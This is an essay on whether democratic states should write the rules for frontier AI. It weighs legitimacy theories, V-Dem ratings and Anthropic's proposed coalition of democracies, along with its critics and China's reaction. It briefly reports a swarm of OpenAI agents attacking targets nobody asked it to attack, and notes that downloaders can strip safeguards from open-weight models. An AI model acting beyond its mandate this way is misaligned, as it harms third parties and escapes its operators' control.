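# Whether democratic states should set the rules for frontier AI when other developers hold different political values

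## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in a few democracies, above all the United States, build most of them. Developers in China are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download. Governments have begun to make rules for frontier models, but they and their advisers disagree about whether democratic states should set those rules when some developers work under governments with different political values.

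Most of the difficulty appears when a regulator in a democracy must decide whether a company may publish a new model. The company's own tests suggest that the model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack on a hospital. The regulator also knows that a developer in another country, outside its jurisdiction, may soon publish an equally capable model. If the regulator refuses, the company loses customers and the world may still get the dangerous capability a little later. If it agrees, people everywhere can download the model, including people in countries that had no part in the decision, and nobody can take it back.

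The regulator faces three questions: who is entitled to make the rule, who is able to enforce it, and whose rule would reduce the risk. People can easily answer one and assume the others are settled, so some invented cases may help.

Suppose a French regulator forbids a company in Paris to publish a model. An elected parliament gave the regulator its powers, and French courts will back it. Two months later, a developer in Hangzhou publishes an equally capable model. France had the right to make its rule and the means to enforce it, but the rule only delayed the publication of such a model by two months. Now suppose the Chinese government orders the Hangzhou developer to hold its model back. That government was not chosen in a competitive election, so on some accounts of legitimacy it had no right to give the order. It can still enforce the order, and people in Paris and São Paulo are safer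 as a result. Or suppose both governments sign a treaty against publishing such models, but the treaty doesn't provide for inspections. It would reduce the risk if both sides kept it, but neither could tell whether the other did.

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) explain that national law alone falls short because AI's side effects cross borders and the firms developing it can work across several jurisdictions. States with lighter rules may also gain a competitive edge, which invites a race to the bottom, so common rules could be in everyone's interest. This is a good argument for common rules, but it leaves open who should write them.

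### Models, weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, whether or not it also publishes the code and training data. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access, so it can monitor for abuse, refuse customers or withdraw the model.

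Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A closed model's filters run on the developer's computers, where users cannot access them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmful requests. A regulator judging an open-weight release therefore has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards.

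Risk assessment means estimating in advance what harm a model could do or help people do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. For example, testers might give the model some software and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw. The result means little without a comparison, and much of the debate about publishing weights concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with available tools.

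A group of developers' lead is the time between the release of its best models and the release of equally capable models by another group. How long a refusal would keep a capability out of circulation depends on this lead. The lead depends partly on compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run models, which is why governments take an interest in who may buy chips. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lead because the new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without the full cost of developing them.

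### Which states are democratic

A democratic state here means one whose citizens can choose and remove their government in free and competitive elections. States meet this description to different degrees. The best-known detailed ratings come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, suffrage and the freedoms of speech and association that make elections meaningful. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds legislative and judicial checks on the executive, the rule of law and equal civil liberties. Both indices run from 0 to 1. Most of the underlying ratings come from country experts, usually five or more for each indicator.

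From the same data Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four types. Liberal democracies have free elections and effective checks on the executive. Electoral democracies have the elections but weaker checks. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them fair. In closed autocracies, as Our World in Data puts the distinction, citizens have no right to choose either the chief executive or the legislature through multiparty elections. For the five countries that matter most below, the report gives these results for 2025:

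| Country | Type in 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy, possibly electoral | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.69 |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | 0.57 |
| China | Closed autocracy | Lowest tenth of countries |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Lowest fifth of countries |

The United States is new to the list, having counted as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years. Its score was 0.75 in 2024. In a statement on the data, V-Dem's steering committee puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62 after allowing for measurement error, and attributes the fall mainly to weaker constraints on the executive, weaker rule of law and less media freedom. Indicators of how elections are conducted barely changed, but experts rate many of them only in election years, so their 2025 values still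 reflect the 2024 election.

The boundaries between the types deserve less trust than the scores. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report, and the steering committee does not endorse the four-way scheme. Other organisations measure somewhat different things. The Pew Research Center notes, for example, that the Economist Intelligence Unit includes political culture. These differences don't affect the distinction between France and China, but they do affect what the United States can claim. American voters can still remove their government, so the country meets the definition above. However, its ability to catch and correct a government's mistakes between elections has weakened, and that is when a regulator would make a decision about an AI model.

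### Where political values enter

A state's values are distinct from those of the companies inside it. The managers of an AI company in California are unelected, yet they decide what a model used across the world will refuse to do. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that such companies exercise something close to public authority without public authorisation. They can copy the forms of public institutions, as Meta did when it set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions on users' posts. On his account, careful procedure can justify how a company uses its power, but it does not explain why the company should hold that power. The distinction between state and company also applies in China, where developers have to obey Chinese law but their engineers may worry about biological weapons as much as anyone in San Francisco does. The character of the government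 is poor evidence of how much those engineers worry.

Political values most obviously affect what a government counts as harm. Governments of every kind have reason to fear a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but they disagree about speech, and each will describe the model it prefers as safe. A government that regards criticism of its ruling party as a threat to public order will want a model to refuse to write it, while a government with strong free-speech law may regard that refusal as harmful.

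Governments also differ over whether they mean to protect their own citizens, people everywhere, or the rulers themselves. Elections give rulers a reason to protect their own citizens, but not people abroad. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, observe that a democratic government is supposed to answer to its own people, and that democracies therefore tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. For example, American voters can punish a president for a cyberattack on an American hospital, but a patient in Nairobi has no vote to use against that president if a hospital there is attacked.

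The remaining difference is how easily other governments can check a state's claims that its developers test their models or have stopped work on a dangerous one. Independent courts, a free press and a legislature that can summon officials make a false claim harder to keep up. A closed autocracy has little of this, so outsiders have to rely on inspection or their own intelligence services. Democracies keep secrets too, especially where they see national security at stake. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, urged like-minded democracies to coordinate their rules around democratic principles. It also warned that, as AI grows more powerful and dangerous, democratic governments will themselves be tempted by mass surveillance. Democracies that adopt it would weaken their best argument for setting the rules.

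### Three tests of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to obey, as distinct from the power to enforce them. Buchanan and Keohane separate this normative sense from the sociological one, in which an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has the right to rule. Abiri uses the sociological sense. Buchanan and Keohane add that people have a reason to comply with a legitimate rule whether or not they like its content, and that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People who disagree about what a just arrangement would be can still agree that an institution deserves support.

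The most familiar test is the consent of the governed. Citizens elect lawmakers, and the lawmakers' rules bind the citizens. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), the philosopher Robert Goodin explains that a law binds you in that it applies to you, you can be penalized for breaking it, and, if a legitimate authority made it, you also have a moral reason to obey. By the test of consent, the French parliament has a clear right to restrain a company in Paris but no right to restrain a developer in Hangzhou who never had a vote in France.

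Between states, the counterpart is the consent of governments, and Buchanan and Keohane's account of it bears directly on AI. They reject the view that joint rules need every state's consent. They argue that a government that systematically violates its own citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring universal consent would give tyrannies a veto. The usual reply is that the requirement protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them. This point counts against a powerful democracy acting alone as much as it does against an autocracy's veto. They do treat the consent of democracies as close to necessary. But even that consent may mean little when a weak state would suffer too much by staying out, and a state's right to refuse rules for itself falls well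 short of entitling it to make rules for others.

A more demanding test is the all-affected principle, which holds that the people whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that I should have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life. Goodin gave the principle its most expansive form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). In the later article, he restates it as including everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this would give everyone in the world a vote on everything, and that such a democracy may be politically impossible and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

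Goodin keeps the principle because the alternative seems worse to him. If democracy sets no standard for who belongs to the voting public, then a country where one person in a thousand votes is no less democratic than one where every adult does. Critics answer that his version of the principle is useless for its original purpose. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle which includes everybody cannot tell us where to draw the boundary of any deciding group. The paper also questions whether people with unequal stakes should have equal votes. These objections are weaker for AI than they might be elsewhere, because a frontier model that anyone can download may well affect people in every country, as the broad reading assumes, and because a regulator can give foreigners some voice, for instance through consultation,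 without giving them a vote.

The last test concerns results and accountability. Buchanan and Keohane offer it as a middle way between state consent alone and global democracy, which they think the world lacks the institutions and common public to sustain. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must bring benefits that the alternatives do not, and its conduct must match its professed aims. It must also stay open to outside criticism, so that people beyond the member states can press it to revise its goals. Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, criticises this standard. His summary of it puts the ongoing consent of democratic states first, and a non-democracy would be most likely to object to that condition. The standard was also designed for bodies like the World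 Trade Organization. Applying it to one country's AI regulator stretches it, but this seems fair when the regulator's decisions reach as far as a trade rule does.

The French regulator would decide on different grounds under each test. Under the consent test, it would follow French law, whether that law permits or forbids publication. Under the all-affected principle, it would be uneasy about a refusal, which would deny people abroad a useful tool, and more uneasy about permission, which would expose them to a danger they could not vote on. Under the test of results, it would need to consider the evidence. If an equal model will appear in Hangzhou in two months, a refusal protects people for two months, and the regulator has to show that this outweighs the drawbacks of refusing.

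### Three ways to set rules

A state can set rules most directly by passing laws that bind its own developers. A statute can require a company to test a model, report accidents or withhold the weights, and courts can fine a company that does not comply. The people who live under the law also elect the legislators who write it. But the law cannot stop developers abroad from doing what it forbids.

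A state can extend its reach by putting conditions on markets and supplies. It can admit a foreign developer's product only if the developer meets its rules, or forbid its own firms to sell chips or model access to certain buyers. How well this works depends on how badly the other side needs the market or the goods. Such pressure also weakens the claim that foreign developers and buyers consent to the rules. A developer can in principle give up the European market, but its choice is about as voluntary as a poor country's decision to join the World Trade Organization. A buyer who is refused chips has no choice. Both methods are hard to apply to published model weights, because they cross a border without a sale.

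The third way is agreement between states, through hard law, such as a treaty, or soft law, such as guidelines and technical standards. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. They found no central body among them, and their examples, the UNESCO recommendation and the OECD principles, are soft law. An agreement can win the consent of the governments it binds and, if China joins, can cover developers that Western statutes don't reach, but it needs some way to check that the parties comply.

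Governments can combine these methods. A coalition of democracies, meaning a group of democratic states that coordinate their AI rules, share chips among themselves and restrict access for others, would use all three. Its members would pass laws at home, make an agreement with one another and put conditions on supplies to other countries, whose people would have no vote on any of these measures.

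## The proposal for a coalition of democracies

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued in some detail for a coalition of democracies. They did so in three texts published in 2026: a company paper in May about competition with China, an essay by Amodei in June about AI policy in general, and another in September about slowing AI development. Anthropic would profit from several of the proposed measures, so its claims need support from outside the company.

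Anthropic had already said after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that democratic societies must lead in AI, and it linked that lead to governing the supply chain. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could support export controls after years of warning about racing, he replied that the two weren't really opposed. By January 2026 he was saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk.

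### What the three texts propose

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American policymakers have tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to write the rules. Other countries find the United States a more attractive partner, the market for American AI grows, and the lead grows with it. In the other, policymakers have done nothing. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing puts them to use faster in its army and economy, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Authoritarian governments then shape the norms. Anthropic assigns no probability to either scenario. It says the United States currently leads by "at least several months" but calls such estimates uncertain.

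In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that democracies form a global coalition to build AI according to their common values. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. For the United States, the paper proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If members adopted compatible tests, companies would have less paperwork and regulators could learn from one another.

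The plan also includes mutual defence. Members would share intelligence and jointly ensure that they had enough AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and classified computing. They would coordinate economic support if AI destroyed jobs across borders, and they might harmonise the approval of new medicines. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt limits on its own government's use of AI.

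Amodei expects the coalition to begin with democracies that already agree with one another, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally every country would eventually join. He also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. He doesn't say who would decide on admissions, how members would vote, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

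In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to help build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and compliance can be verified.

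The same essay proposes measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, lists refusing to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Amodei sees these measures as part of the slowdown. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a longer lead would leave more time for testing. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

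### The argument and its evidence

Amodei and Anthropic spread their argument over many pages. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. AI will soon decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. Governments can use AI to make repression much deeper and perhaps permanent.
3. The countries that lead in AI will shape the rules for it.
4. Democracies can be trusted with that role more than authoritarian states can.
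5. A large democratic lead makes safety talks with authoritarian states more likely to succeed.

The conclusion is that democracies should work together to keep the lead and set the rules.

Amodei supports the claim about power with a thought experiment. Suppose a data centre holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, and a government puts ten million of them to work on military strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on weapons research. A country three years behind might then be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. The comparison rests on two disputed assumptions, that AI of this kind is coming soon and that armies can turn its ideas into equipment.

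Anthropic has more concrete evidence from cybersecurity. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit, so a government that had such a model first would have a real advantage. However, the figure comes from the company that sells the model. It also concerns only software, so it gives little reason to expect the same advantage in tank production or economic growth.

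Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that democracies need enough AI to deter and defend, but he asks what it means to lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another has more AI working in factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, components, energy, engineers and supply lines, and a better model supplies none of these by itself. He argues that a lead would matter if it gave one side a specific advantage, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side cannot detect or recover from, and if that advantage lasted beyond the next model release.

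Anthropic's May paper partly agrees with him. It counts domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability as fronts of the competition, alongside model quality, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. This makes the first premise more believable, but it also makes the plan less convincing, because a 12- to 24-month lead in models might not bring the security Anthropic expects.

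Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient tools of states when he discusses China. This is slightly unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risks of misaligned AI, and that even if they avoid those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. His remark in the same passage that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is weaker, because his main example of AI out of control is an American company's swarm, and he reports similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic.

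The evidence that AI makes repression easier is stronger than the evidence that it could make repression permanent. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, inform and arrest, and those people can refuse. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human watchers could not have managed. The claim about permanence is a forecast, and Amodei himself writes "potentially permanent". Regimes also fall because of lost wars, failing economies and quarrels among the rulers, and neither text explains how AI would remove all of these causes. Still, even a small chance of permanent tyranny would be worth considerable effort to avoid.

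Anthropic mostly asserts that whoever leads in AI will shape the rules. Its closest thing to a precedent is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which sold abroad by being cheap and good enough. But Huawei's example suggests that influence follows sales, which a country can win without having the best technology. A lead also gives a government only the opportunity to set rules, and it may not want to. After the September essay, President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report. If American officials think this way, a longer lead will make American models more powerful without leading to more rules.

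On trust, Anthropic simply states its belief that democratically elected governments should hold the responsibility. Elections, courts and a free press give that belief some support, but these institutions mainly protect people inside the democracy, and they can weaken.

The claim about safety talks matters most to the plan because it makes a contest with China a possible route to cooperation. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make rules. It adds that a country far ahead has something to bargain with. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic names no case in which a large technological lead brought a rival to an agreement.

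Seeking a lasting lead over China may make a deal less likely. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He does want Washington to be ready to threaten China's trade, but to encourage a deal that restrains both sides. In his view, leverage works when the stronger party is willing to trade it away. Amodei seems less willing to do that. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that the restrictions will widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. A Chinese negotiator who read that would ask what China could gain by agreeing to slow down.

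A very large lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that is generally as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. The warning is not evidence that Chinese leaders plan to do either. A close race has its own dangers, as Anthropic says, but the warning shows that a longer lead can increase one risk while reducing another.

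The two governments have meanwhile agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, without a 12 to 24 month gap. Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's part in this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay. A hotline requires much less of either side than a limit on development would, so leverage may still matter for the harder agreements. The sequel describes his third step as seeking coordination with China while holding firm on export controls.

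### Countries outside the coalition

Soon after the June essay appeared, Jordan Ryan criticised its international half in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and he credits Amodei with breaking from the industry's position. But he objects that the risks don't stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten people whichever side their government was on. Rules against it therefore need verification, the ability to see what developers are doing wherever the danger is, and legitimacy, which for Ryan means that those who must comply helped shape the rules. He thinks a coalition would find both difficult.

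Ryan points to the nuclear age, when states built a treaty and an inspection system for rivals as well as friends. He also raises a problem with his own view. Countries spent a decade negotiating ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the talks. Ryan concludes that work on verifying AI should begin early. One could as easily conclude that democracies shouldn't wait for a universal agreement before testing their own models. Most frontier developers work in countries that would probably be founding members, so a coalition could send evaluators into their offices long before the United Nations agreed on a text. Ryan is right that those evaluators would learn nothing about a laboratory in Hangzhou. Amodei conceded this in the third step of his September plan, but he made that step the last and most uncertain.

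Ryan notes that the June essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible beneficiaries of the coalition. Yet many of them are among the countries most exposed to harm from AI. Their hospitals cannot take many extra patients in an epidemic, their power and water systems often have weak cyber defences, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting, and he wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

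Amodei would presumably answer that such countries can join. But a country that joined in the fifth year would have to accept tests and definitions that the founders had written in the first. If Kenya cared most about attacks on mobile payments, and the founders had designed their cyber tests around American banks, Kenya would join too late to change much. The coalition could meet much of this objection by giving such countries seats on the committee that writes the tests, which would not give them access to chips or military secrets. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone could shut out the same countries. Kumari (2026) observes in *AI slow down* that the two powers' decisions could end up governing AI for everyone else.

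### How China responded

Chinese officials and state media replied to the September essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, WYSO reports. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The charge looks even odder because the American president had rejected the essay's main proposal.

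The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook. Its commentary, *Targeting China's AI*, said that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, widen the gap and negotiate afterwards, and that his true purpose was to exclude China from global AI governance. The commentary's description of the order of his measures is reasonably accurate. The charge of exclusion fits the June coalition better than the September plan, whose third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

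Chinese researchers put the complaint more carefully. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by calling for both cooperation with China and restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. People's Daily Online republished his remarks. States do restrain each other and negotiate at the same time, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But doing both is difficult in practice, and the problem is also raised outside state media. In the NPR report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute. Amodei makes no offer in his essays that would answer her question, such as naming restrictions the United States might relax if China let inspectors into its data centres.

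The reaction also showed that Chinese officials fear an American lead much as Amodei fears a Chinese one. In an essay published that same weekend, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that certain nations and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. American officials could raise the same concern. Chen also feared for China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". The two governments disagree on this, because Americans would consider much of what he would call a threat to be free speech. Talks about hacking are therefore more likely to succeed than talks about what a model may say.

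Another criticism concerns tone. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against common threats. He admits that the study covered the public, not leaders, and that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound. He suggests that both sides discuss what each stands to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks. Harsh language is probably a small obstacle for governments that already distrust each other, but it may matter more in the United States, where a president who signs an agreement with China has to defend it to voters who have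 heard for years that China is the enemy.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

Several Chinese critics and some American ones have said that the essay serves Anthropic's business. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

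The proposal would help Anthropic fairly directly. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and rules against distillation protect its models from cheaper imitation. The May paper also recommends that the US government promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open-weight models were challenging the company on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who says he once worked with Amodei, argued that if people believe AI will settle the future of civilisation, they begin to see an AI company as strategic infrastructure rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation.

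Other companies also talk this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used the story of a race with China since about 2017 to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and export controls. Unlike many of them, Anthropic asks for binding rules on itself, including a government power to block its models. It has also turned customers away. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, said it was the only frontier company to refuse service to firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those firms are based. These steps cost money, though strict rules can also suit a rich company, which can follow them more easily than a small one can.

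None of this makes the argument false, but it is a reason to be careful with the claims that Anthropic has a strong interest in believing: that export controls work, that distillation explains much of China's progress, and that a longer American lead will make everyone safer. Anthropic has no special reason to exaggerate the repression in Xinjiang, which others have documented extensively.

### Rules for people who have no vote

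If all five premises are true, they show that democracies should want to lead and why others might be glad if they did. They don't show that a democracy has the right to make rules for people abroad. A doctor has no right to control her neighbour's diet, even if she knows better than he does what he should eat.

If Congress requires tests of American models, the rule also affects people who cannot vote in congressional elections. A student in Jakarta, for example, could lose access to a model because it failed the test. The United States has probably not governed her in the full sense, since nobody owes her an American product. A company that refuses to sell is using its own freedom, and so is a state that blocks the export of a dangerous product.

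The coalition goes further, because it would withhold chips partly to change how other countries behave. Amodei wants staying outside to become less and less attractive. Once a group of states controls something that every economy needs and supplies it only to governments that accept its standards, refusing to sell becomes little different from giving orders. A coalition needs only a right to protect itself if it withholds chips to keep them out of weapons, but it needs some authority over a foreign government's people if it withholds them until that government changes its laws.

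The plan does well on the test of consent among its members but badly among outsiders. States would join by choice and keep authority over their own affairs, but their consent counts for less if refusing would hurt them, as Amodei intends. The plan does worse under the all-affected principle. In September Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how this technology is used, but his plan gives people outside the democracies no way to have one. The seats Ryan proposes for exposed countries would let them speak but not vote.

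The coalition does best on the test of results. If shared testing kept a model from helping someone start an epidemic, people in Jakarta would benefit as much as people in Boston, and they might have good reason to support the coalition without having elected it. Buchanan and Keohane would also ask whether the coalition's conduct matched its professed aims. It would not if the coalition restricted chips in the name of safety while its president refused all safety rules. They would ask, too, whether outsiders could challenge the coalition, and the June essay provides no procedure for a non-member to contest a decision.

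In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how far liberal states may press their standards on others. He imagined representatives of peoples choosing principles for their dealings without knowing how large or strong their own people were. He thought they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, be equal parties to the agreements that bind them, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights. Rawls believed that some non-liberal peoples, which he called decent, would accept these principles too. A decent people has no aggressive aims, secures basic human rights and consults its members through some regular procedure in which they can dissent, even if it holds no competitive elections. His example was Kazanistan, an invented country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths can worship freely.

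Rawls argued that liberal states must tolerate decent peoples, which means treating them as equals and not using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make them liberal. He even thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to offer them subsidies as an incentive to become more liberal. But he held that liberal and decent peoples may put pressure on outlaw states, which make war for their own advantage or gravely violate human rights, and may intervene in extreme cases. He also accepted that liberal states might keep nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states and prevent them from getting such weapons.

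The coalition only partly fits this scheme. Rawls would ask whether a government attacks its neighbours and respects basic rights before asking whether it holds elections. The repression in Xinjiang would count heavily against China, and if advanced AI resembles a nuclear weapon, his argument gives some support to withholding the chips. Kazanistan is a harder case. Amodei would let it join if it rejected AI-powered repression, a condition Rawls could accept on human rights grounds. But Amodei also wants members to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, such as a citizen's right to AI as good as the government's in any legal dispute with it. Offering Kazanistan chips in return for adopting such safeguards looks very much like the incentive that Rawls thought unreasonable.

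Critics of Rawls reply that he protects peoples at the expense of persons. A dissident in Kazanistan might welcome foreign pressure, and would find little comfort in her government being classed as decent. On their view, the coalition may ask for more than Rawls allows, but even these critics would want it to be accountable to the people it claims to help.

The authority the coalition needs therefore depends on the rule. A common test for whether models help with biological weapons needs very little, because it protects everyone from an attack without interfering in how any country governs itself. The coalition can justify conditions on surveillance by basic rights, as long as the conditions stay close to those rights. Rules on what a model may say about politics or religion would need far more authority than a government gets from winning an American or French election, and Amodei sensibly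 leaves such speech off his list of dangers for mandatory testing.

### When a democracy is the danger

A democracy can stop being one, which the argument so far has not taken into account. The United States would be the coalition's strongest member, and its V-Dem democracy score fell sharply in 2025. A plan that gives democracies a large lead because they are democracies needs a provision for what happens if the leading country is no longer democratic.

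Amodei takes this danger seriously in his June essay. He imagines an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and software that infers the most private details of every citizen's life from data anyone can buy. He proposes four limits for the United States. Courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through a judge who can switch them off. The government should not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Congress should close the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's. He adds that companies need checks too, and cites as an example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

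These are sensible limits, and the ban on using autonomous weapons domestically would be fairly easy to state in law. But a government has to adopt them even though they are inconvenient for it, and the government most likely to misuse AI is the least likely to accept them. They also protect citizens better than foreigners. Amodei sees no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans but accepts a case for using them against foreign adversaries. People in other countries could reasonably ask who would stop a mistaken attack on their towns.

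Defenders of the coalition can reply that the comparison is with China, where the ruling party faces no competitive elections. An American president who abuses AI still faces elections, state governments and a press that can report the abuse. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want that lead to be overwhelming. If AI can make tyranny permanent, as Amodei argues, then tyranny would be most dangerous in a country that no other can match. His premise is therefore a reason to want several countries to be able to resist whichever of them becomes tyrannical.

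The coalition might provide this, since the United States doesn't make advanced chips alone. Anthropic credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with technologies that the chips depend on. If an American president used AI to track judges and journalists, the Dutch and Japanese governments could threaten to withhold machines and materials that American AI companies need. But in the coalition the June essay describes, members share these things freely with one another. The founding agreement would have to let them suspend sharing when a member breaks the rules, and specify who decides whether it has. The United States would have to accept both provisions while it was still the strongest member.

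## Laws in the United States, where most frontier developers are

A coalition of democracies would rely heavily on what its strongest member, the United States, does at home. State legislatures have passed some laws on frontier AI, but Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the White House has spent a year trying to override the states. How much this matters to people in other countries depends first on how much frontier AI development American law can reach.

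### How many democracies build frontier models

The best-known count of important AI models comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Its latest totals, reported by The Next Web (2026), are 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese companies. Fudan University's summary of the same research gives the figures for 2023 and 2024.

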